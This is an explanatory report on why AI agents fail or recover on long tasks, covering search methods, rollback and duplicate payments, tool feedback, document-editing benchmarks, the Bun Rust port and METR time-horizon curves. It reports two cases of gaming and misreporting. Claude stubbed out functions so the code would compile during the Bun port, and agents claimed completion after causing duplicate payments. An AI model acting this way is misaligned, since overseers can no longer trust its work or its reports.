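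Chen and colleagues measured how accurate an evaluator has to be for tree search to do better than best-of-N selection. They had the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama write database queries and short programs for school math problems. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they computed scores from the correct answers and then inverted a chosen share of the scores. Tree search did worse when the evaluator was right at most 80% of the time, and began to do better at about 90%. Even with a perfect evaluator, the gain was modest. On one set of database questions, best-of-N got 71.0% right and tree search got 76.2%.

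The researchers then used real language models as evaluators. Given a right and a wrong query from that set, GPT-3.5 scored the right one higher in 67% of cases. This rate rose to 90% when the model was also shown whether each query ran and what it returned. But tree search with this improved evaluator got 66.0% of the questions right, and best-of-N got 67.0%. On a harder set of database questions, with CodeLlama as the evaluator, tree search took about 296 seconds per question and best-of-N took about 17.

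These models date from 2023, and the 90% threshold probably depends on the task. One reason to expect a high threshold is that tree search relies on the evaluator at every branch. A search that never goes back and has to choose correctly at ten branches succeeds only 35% of the time if its evaluator is right 90% of the time. Going back helps if the scores on the wrong branch eventually fall, as they did with the two disks. In many of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, a wrong partial program got a high score and the search explored little else.

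*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) also found little benefit from tree search in mathematics. The search used a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. It did no better than best-of-N, although it generated considerably more tokens. The methods that relied on accurate scores at every step did significantly worse than best-of-N, and the tree method with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions. This suggests that the weak point is judging unfinished work, which a search over a long plan has to do.

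None of this is an argument against search that checks each step exactly, as the Lean systems described earlier do. But such a search may still have to guess which valid steps lead to a proof.

### Parallel attempts compared with one long search

A model can also search within a single text, by writing out a path, abandoning it and trying another. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared this with best-of-N at equal computing cost. They trained small models from scratch on two games:

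- In CountDown, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. There are 1,152 possible search paths.
- In the hard Sudoku puzzles they used, only about 20 of the 81 cells are filled in at the start.

For each game, one model learned from records of a depth-first search, which follows a path until it fails and then returns to the last choice. The other learned only from correct solutions and made several independent attempts at test time. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is reasonable for these games because their answers are easy to check.

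Independent attempts worked better than backtracking on CountDown but worse on Sudoku. On CountDown, the backtracking model learned to copy the inefficient search in its training records, and it tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the original search. The model that made independent attempts needed no more than ten for most of the problems it could solve. When the researchers left the last search step out of the training records, so that the backtracking model had to work it out internally, backtracking did about as well as independent attempts.

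The quality of the search records may also partly explain the difference between the games. The search program that produced them solved 57% of the CountDown problems and 98% of the Sudoku puzzles, so the Sudoku model had much better examples to copy. Sudoku is also a longer task, with about 60 cells to fill, and starting over throws away every correct cell.

With reinforcement learning, the backtracking models found new search strategies and improved substantially, while the direct models got better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at finding a solution across many attempts. A likely reason is that the direct models' attempts became more alike, which removes much of the benefit of making several. These models had only 17 and 38 million parameters, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about how large reasoning models compare.

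One long search also takes more computation than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Attention takes about four times as much computation for one search of 4,000 tokens as for four searches of 1,000. The short searches can also run at the same time.

### What going back restores

In the methods described so far, returning to an earlier state only means discarding some text. An agent that acts on files, databases and other people's systems also has to undo its changes to them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, sometimes including the environment it controls, and a rollback returns the system to that copy. The other kinds of search are also limited by what can be copied or undone. An agent can try ten repairs in ten copies of a software project and keep the best one, but it can't send ten different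 emails to a customer and then choose between them.

Rollback helps only if the fault came after the checkpoint. By the earlier estimate, it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. If the plan wrongly says to move the tower to peg B, an agent returned to an earlier move will follow the same plan again. Nobody reran the agents to test these estimates. The runs were also an easy case for rollback, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

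A model returned to a point before it wrote its plan can write a different one, but it may well make the same mistake again. Telling it what went wrong would help. Wang and colleagues describe AgentRewind, which does something similar by restoring both the agent's context and its environment and adding information from the earlier attempt.

When an agent's actions affect outside systems, a rollback can cause errors. It can erase the agent's record of a payment without reversing the payment. Wang and colleagues cite security researchers who studied five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. Ordinary software can guard against this by resending the identical request, which the server can identify as a repeat. But a language model rewrites the request, perhaps with a slightly different description, so the server may treat it as a new order.

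Several systems from 2026 try to deal with this. Cordon holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole set, so the agent can still withdraw them. ACRFence logs irreversible actions and uses the log after a rollback so that the agent doesn't unknowingly repeat them. Planarian records a compensating action for each change to a remote system, such as a refund for a charge. Compensation can fail, however, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be compensated at all.

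### Retries that repeat an action

An agent can also repeat an action even when it hasn't rolled anything back. Suppose it orders a payment and the bank makes it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the payment had never happened. If it tries again, the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve business workflows, running each task once normally and once with the confirmation removed. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On the tasks they could complete normally, they succeeded in 46.7% of the runs with the confirmation removed. When the software retried after any error, it duplicated an action in 512 of 960 trials (53.3%), including every trial on the five workflows with no protection against repeats.

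The main experiment used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and an automatic retry rule, so the duplication rate reflects the rule more than the models' judgment.

The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. The server carries out a request with a given key only once and returns the original result for any repeat. In UndoBench, adding keys to every request lowered the duplication rate only to 45.4%, because only three of the twelve workflows had a server that supported them. Keys prevented every duplicate in those three workflows.

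Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services including billing, email and software deployment. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once. When an action had taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually looked up the result before trying again. But they duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

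The last case never produces an error, so the agent has no reason to check. The delayed request is harder to deal with than it looks. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve it without a key or a known limit on the delay. The argument compares two situations:

1. In one, the payment request is lost and will never arrive. In the other, it will arrive two hours from now.
2. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both situations: no payment.
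3. An agent that always completes the task within an hour has to send the payment again in the first situation.
4. It has seen exactly the same evidence in the second, so it sends the payment again there too, and the customer pays twice.

Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When delayed requests always arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking did everything exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84% of episodes, and an average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every write, it did everything exactly once in 94% of episodes, and episodes took a minute and a half.

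Li also tested a setup in which the services accept keys for every action and the agents decide whether to use them. The table pools four models, one of which is weaker than the rest.

| What went wrong | Duplicates, keys on some actions | Duplicates, keys on every action |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request arrived late | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
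| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached keys in 98% of these episodes without software to do it for them. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. These percentages come from episodes in which Li deliberately caused a fault, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

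Agents sometimes did worse when they could check the result of an action than when they couldn't. When the strongest models could look up the result of an action that had no key, they duplicated the action in about 30% of the episodes where it had taken effect at least partly, or was about to, because they trusted a result that could not yet show the delayed request. When they had no way to look it up, they duplicated the action in only 13% of such episodes, because they usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could see what had really happened.

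In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate payment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A system that chose among finished runs by reading the agents' reports would have no basis for rejecting these runs, and even if it did reject them, the second payment would already have gone through.

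## Feedback from tools and the environment

When a model reviews its own plan, its critique depends only on the text it already has. When it runs a command, the result also depends on the state of the computer, which the text may describe wrongly. Let S be the true state of the environment, C the model's context and K a critique the model writes from C. Then

P(S | C, K) = P(S | C)

The critique can help the model use the evidence in C, as it did when newer models checked their solutions to logic formulas, but it adds no evidence about S. An observation O can, by Bayes' rule:

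odds of an error after seeing O = odds before × P(O | error) / P(O | no error)

Suppose a robot arm solving the Tower of Hanoi misplaces a disk on 1% of its moves, and a camera misreads the board 2% of the time. The camera is then 49 times as likely to report a misplaced disk when there is one as when there isn't (98% versus 2%), so a report raises the chance of an error from 1% to 33%. A second photo showing the same thing raises it to 96% if the camera's errors are independent. An observation that is equally likely with or without an error leaves the chance unchanged. This was the problem with the delayed payments, where a lookup showed no payment whether the request was lost or late.

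### The same plan in an open and a closed loop

An arm following the correct plan for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi could still fail if 1% of its moves are legal but put a disk on the wrong peg. In an open loop, its chance of success is about 1 in 29,000 by LeCun's formula.

In a closed loop, with a perfect camera, the planner checks the board after every move and recalculates the shortest route. At worst, a slip takes the tower one move further from the goal instead of one move closer. Each move therefore brings the tower at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 moves closer to the goal on average, and the arm finishes after about 1,044 moves. It slips about ten times, as it would in the open loop, but each slip adds at most two moves.

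The camera doesn't help if the plan itself names the wrong peg, because the board then matches the plan after every move.

### What feedback has to do

Feedback has to arrive while the error can still be repaired. In the worked example of the three-state model, an uncorrected error becomes fatal with probability 0.05 at each step. The chance that it is still repairable is 95% after one step, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. In the question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible after another two thirds of the run.

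It also has to point to the error, not just to one of its effects. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the TRAVERSE study, faulty actions such as rejected commands made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of those were new mistakes. The rest followed from something earlier. Reasoning errors were new in 69% of cases. An error message usually names the rejected command, so an agent that only rewrites the command may leave the false assumption behind it in place. (As before, language models decided which mistakes were new.)

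Some feedback gives no sign of the error. Wang and colleagues found that some agents passed a tool placeholder text, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. Clear evidence doesn't help if the agent ignores it, which happened in most of their failed runs. Their annotator also estimated, without testing it, that checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have caught the error in 41 of the 95 runs.

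### Software agents and computer-use agents

In the TRAVERSE study, after a first mistake, software agents overlooked the error in 76% of runs but still solved the task in 72%. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

The researchers attribute the difference to the environment. In software work, tests reveal errors and confirm whether a repair worked. If the two software figures cover the same runs, at least 48% of those runs succeeded even though the agent overlooked its mistake. This is possible because an agent can edit code until the tests pass without identifying which of its earlier decisions was wrong. Some of the mistakes may also not have affected the result.

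The explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the feedback. The terminal in the computer-use tasks also prints error messages, though these tasks often lack a test that confirms a repair. They may also be harder, and different models attempted them. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with and without access to the tests. The third domain, biological data analysis, does fit the explanation, since it has few automatic checks and agents both missed their mistakes and failed to fix them.

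### Wrong values without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the feedback by making tools fail on purpose. Six models worked through 24 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as trading, booking travel and controlling a vehicle. In most trials, the software introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. With the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

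| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% |
| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59% |
| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% |

Overall, agents flagged an explicit error in 91.3% of trials and a wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates their detection, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when the value was wrong, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Detection rates were almost the same for all three explicit errors, although each required a different response, so the agents seem to react to the error message more than to the content of the result.

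Only the returned value was wrong, and the tools worked normally afterwards, so checking again would often have exposed the error. But prompting one pair of models to check every result made no difference. Thinking protected the models Sinha tested from their own earlier errors, but it didn't help here. The share of faults noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. This may not hold for reasoning models in general, because only three pairs of models were tested and the difference was clearest in one of them.

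The baseline for the right-hand column is 63%, which is how often two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state. Compared with that, only the missing tool clearly did harm. The 60% for wrong values may understate the harm, because the measure covers only what the agent changed in the environment. An agent that read a wrong account balance and reported it to the user would still count as recovered.

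Noticing a fault was also only weakly related to recovery. For a given kind of fault, agents that noticed it had about 1.5 times the odds of recovering compared with agents that didn't, but differences between models explained part of this gap. A language model judged from the agents' text whether they had noticed a fault, so agents that noticed one without mentioning it were counted as having missed it. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, none of which is a 2026 frontier model.

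### Twenty edits to a document

Many documents come with no error messages at all. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to such documents over a series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. It pairs each editing task with its reverse, so that a perfect model would end up with the document it started from. One pair works like this:

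1. The model receives an accounting ledger and splits it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program written for that field compares the result with the original and scores the match from 0 to 100.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the result, including any errors.

The scoring allows for harmless changes. In a recipe, turning 200 g of butter into 0.2 kg costs nothing, but turning it into 800 g costs a lot. Ten pairs make 20 interactions, after which the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The three best lost about a quarter:

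| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Score after 20 if each pair lost the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

The right-hand column extends the loss from the first pair at a constant rate. The real decline was slower, perhaps because some documents are much harder than others and suffer most of their damage early. Repair of earlier damage probably doesn't explain the difference. A model that alters an amount while splitting the ledger could still catch the mistake in that session by comparing the files with the original. In the next session the original is gone and nothing shows that the amount is wrong, so r in the three-state model is close to zero.

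Drops of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total loss, though 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such drop. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it. Like Kraishan's wrong values, these alterations are easy to miss, since a user may notice a missing page but not a changed number.

Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the model's context raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

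Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4. The extra tool calls lengthened the context, and the models mostly used the tools to rewrite files by hand. The models also got no feedback on whether an edit had preserved the content unless they wrote a check themselves. The researchers describe their harness as basic, so a better one may well help. Still, the result shows that a model can have tools without getting corrective feedback from them.

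The benchmark is harsher than much everyday editing because many of its tasks restructure the whole document and nobody reviews the result between edits. The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores have risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and includes a package manager, a test runner and other programming tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is a company's account of its own product.

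The work went through several kinds of feedback:

1. Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and Sumner tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the files. For each change, two other copies, which saw only the new code and not the author's reasoning, looked for bugs.
3. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The software grouped them by file and handed them out as tasks.
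4. Once the program compiled, other copies fixed crashes and then failing tests. Within two days of the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
5. Sumner merged the port when the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

Translating Bun into Rust took only about two of the rewrite's 11 days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the remaining time went into fixing errors. The compiler reported about one error for every 33 lines of the original code, although one mistake can cause several errors, and some errors came from splitting the code into smaller packages. If every line had to be right the first time, a 50% chance of success would require at most one wrong line in about 770,000. The rewrite succeeded because the compiler and tests exposed errors that the models could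 then fix.

The feedback was timely and specific. Compiler errors included the file and line, and a failing test came with a record of where the program had stopped. The test suite was also unusually thorough, with about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests on Linux. Because the tests were in TypeScript, the same suite could check both versions. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of the tests.

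But each check had gaps. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the task. He stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers also caught bugs in code that compiled cleanly, including one where the program would have freed the same memory twice.

The finished port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now didn't. Sumner explains four of them:

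- A line of code that updated the development server stood inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. The feature worked in debug builds and failed in release builds.
- Some text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program instead of loading.
- A placeholder number, never replaced, cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.
- One command printed a stray letter "r" after package names.

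Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A test could catch these only if it covered the right case and ran in the right kind of build. More tests of the same ordinary cases would have missed them, much as repeated checks by one verifier keep missing the same kinds of errors. The team has since run Bun's parsers on about 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

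We can't turn the 19 regressions into an error rate, because they are only the ones people found in the eight weeks after the merge. But the port works in practice. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

### How far success in code carries over

The Bun port had advantages that even most software projects lack. The old program defined the right behavior in nearly every case, and Sumner's team had built up its tests over five years. The agents could change code without affecting users. Sumner also watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the process when it went wrong, so the port doesn't show what the models would have done unattended.

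Feedback is only one reason models do well with code. In DELEGATE-52, 17 of the 19 models kept Python files almost perfectly intact over 20 interactions without running anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did this in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes in Python to begin with, perhaps because developers can train them on code with automatic rewards. Adding checks to another field would raise the repair rate r, but wouldn't by itself give a model the low error rate q it has in Python.

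When a model splits a ledger by expense category, a short script can compare the number of transactions and their total before and after. This check takes very little compute, runs while the original is still available, and would catch a lost entry or, in most cases, a changed amount. It wouldn't detect a flight filed under office supplies, because the count and total would stay the same. A script could compare each entry with its old category if the ledger recorded one, but otherwise someone has to judge what the expense was for.

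For a market forecast or a legal strategy, the most informative feedback may come months later, when the market moves or a court rules, and even then it may not show which step of the reasoning was wrong. An agent doing this kind of work gets almost no feedback it can use to correct its errors along the way, even if it has many tools. The Bun port is good evidence that agents can complete very long tasks when they have fast and specific checks, but it is weak evidence about tasks like these.

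## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about error

The most widely quoted measurements of long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which compares agents' success rates on tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. These measurements record only whether an agent succeeded, not what happened along the way. Success should fall steeply as tasks get longer if errors compound, and more gently if agents correct them. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out which of these happens within a run from the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

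### How METR measures task length

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
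2. An AI agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls. Setting the probability to 80% gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

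The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. Separate small jobs don't add up to a longer task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because no problem depends on the others.

The task lengths are approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task, and that for 29% of the tasks METR has to use an expert's estimate instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length.

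### A half-life for agents

The simplest explanation of the curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

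P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, because 2^(−0.322) = 0.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

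Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow, because in the three-state model an agent that repairs 83% of its errors also has a nearly constant, though lower, hazard of irreversible failure. A constant hazard would mean that failures arrive at a steady rate, but it wouldn't show how many errors the agent repaired between them.

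Claude Opus 4.5 fits the prediction much less well. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. A constant hazard would also have given the model a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, rather than 80%. METR attributed the gap to an unusually flat curve of success rate against task length.

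Part of that flatness came from METR's method. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had included by mistake and that had generally lowered the 80% horizons. Zhao fit a curve to the same release without this penalty, using a slightly different selection of tasks, and estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at only 132 minutes. The slope of that fit implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. That ratio is still below a third, but no lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

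The slope is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. METR took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the results, it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The original curve had to be flat to allow for a few failures on tasks that should have been trivial. Errors in the measured task lengths also flatten the curve, because some tasks labeled as short are really long and vice versa.

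### A falling hazard

If the hazard isn't constant, a natural next step is to let it rise or fall steadily. Hamilton (2026) did this in a blog post that fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive, to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the curve's scale and κ sets its shape. The hazard at time t is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

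Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles, and at 0.37 it falls by 35%. He took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do so better. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

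In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He gave little weight to the new curve's better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes would imply a κ of about 0.48 on a Weibull curve, close to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate for the model was similar to those for other agents. The penalty that METR removed a month later may explain part of the discrepancy.

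The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. The table shows what four curves would predict for an agent whose 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 10% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 72 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 24% |
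| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 34% |

METR's curve with β = 1 and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 give similar success rates on 16-hour tasks, but the task lengths they predict for 99% reliability differ by a factor of 12. Hamilton compared the two types of curve on 14 models, and each type fitted seven better. He estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

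The human data seem to show the clearest departure from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the second figure would be about 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, but 12 hours is eight.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different abilities, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

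### How a mixture of tasks produces the same curve

Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that the same thing could happen with tasks. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 5% chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent never gets better or worse during a task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
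|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 44% | 8.2% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33% | 5.3% |

The right-hand column shows the apparent hazard, calculated as if the overall curve came from a single process. It falls from 27.5% to 5.3%, although each task's real hazard is fixed at either 5% or 50%. Half of the tasks are hard at the start, but by four hours 93% of the successes are on easy tasks, so the apparent hazard is much closer to 5% than to 50%.

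The apparent hazard can fall even when the hazard rises within every task. If the hourly chance of failure started at 4% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and both rose by one percentage point every hour, the apparent hazard for an equal mix of the two would fall from 27% in the first hour to 11% in the fifth.

Zhao proves that this problem affects METR's curve in general. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success is exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where s is a fixed time scale. The shape k describes what happens within a task, in the same way as κ describes the overall curve. A suitable spread of difficulties can produce METR's curve for any k that is at least as large as β. The overall slope therefore sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit:

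- If β is below 1, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.
- If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising.
- If β is above 1, it must be rising.

The same limit applies to the Weibull curve, so Hamilton's κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, below the range Hamilton found for the leading models. More tasks or better measurements wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

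METR's tasks differ a lot in difficulty, even when they take people about the same time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of all model-task pairs. If success depended only on task length and runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%.

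They also found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for any argument that assumes each extra minute of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

### Running the same task twice

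Running the same task more than once can show whether tasks differ in difficulty, which the overall success rate does not. In the two-group example, a single run succeeds on 49% of three-hour tasks. If these tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 24% of the time. In the example, both succeed 37.5% of the time, because most of the successes are on easy tasks.

A single run also succeeds on exactly 37.5% of six-hour tasks. When the hazard rate is constant, getting through three hours twice is as likely as getting through six hours once. This holds for each task and therefore for the average, however the tasks differ.

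If the hazard rises during a task, the last three hours of a six-hour task are more dangerous than the first three. Getting through three hours twice is then easier than getting through six hours once, and the two-run success rate matches the single-run rate on tasks shorter than six hours. If the hazard falls, it matches the rate on tasks longer than six hours. In Zhao's model,

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

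The matching task is four times as long if k = 0.5, twice as long if k = 1, and 1.4 times as long if k = 2. Zhao estimates 1/k from METR's public records of individual runs. The hazard falls if 1/k is above one and rises if it is below one.

In none of Zhao's main analyses did any model have a 95% interval entirely above one. Zhao treats this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence that there isn't one. For frontier models, here those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below one:

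| Runs and tasks included | Original suite of 170 tasks | Newer suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the estimate from different batches was 0.43, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.79. The model's success rate for two runs of a one-hour task was about the same as for one run of an 81-minute task. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

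The results from the newer suite are much less clear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced that suite, reports that people were timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so restricting the analysis to timed tasks removes most of the long ones. The smaller sample probably widens the intervals, but the estimates also move toward one. Across all the models Zhao could analyze, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both subsets have a higher median than the full set, so pooling them may itself make the hazard seem to rise, though the three medians don't cover the same models. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests.

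### What the repeated-runs test assumes

Zhao lists several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault ruins every run launched at the same time, those runs all fail for a reason unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this, unless the same fault affects several batches. Another assumption is that the single-run success rates follow METR's curve. Random errors in the human times probably hide a rising hazard.

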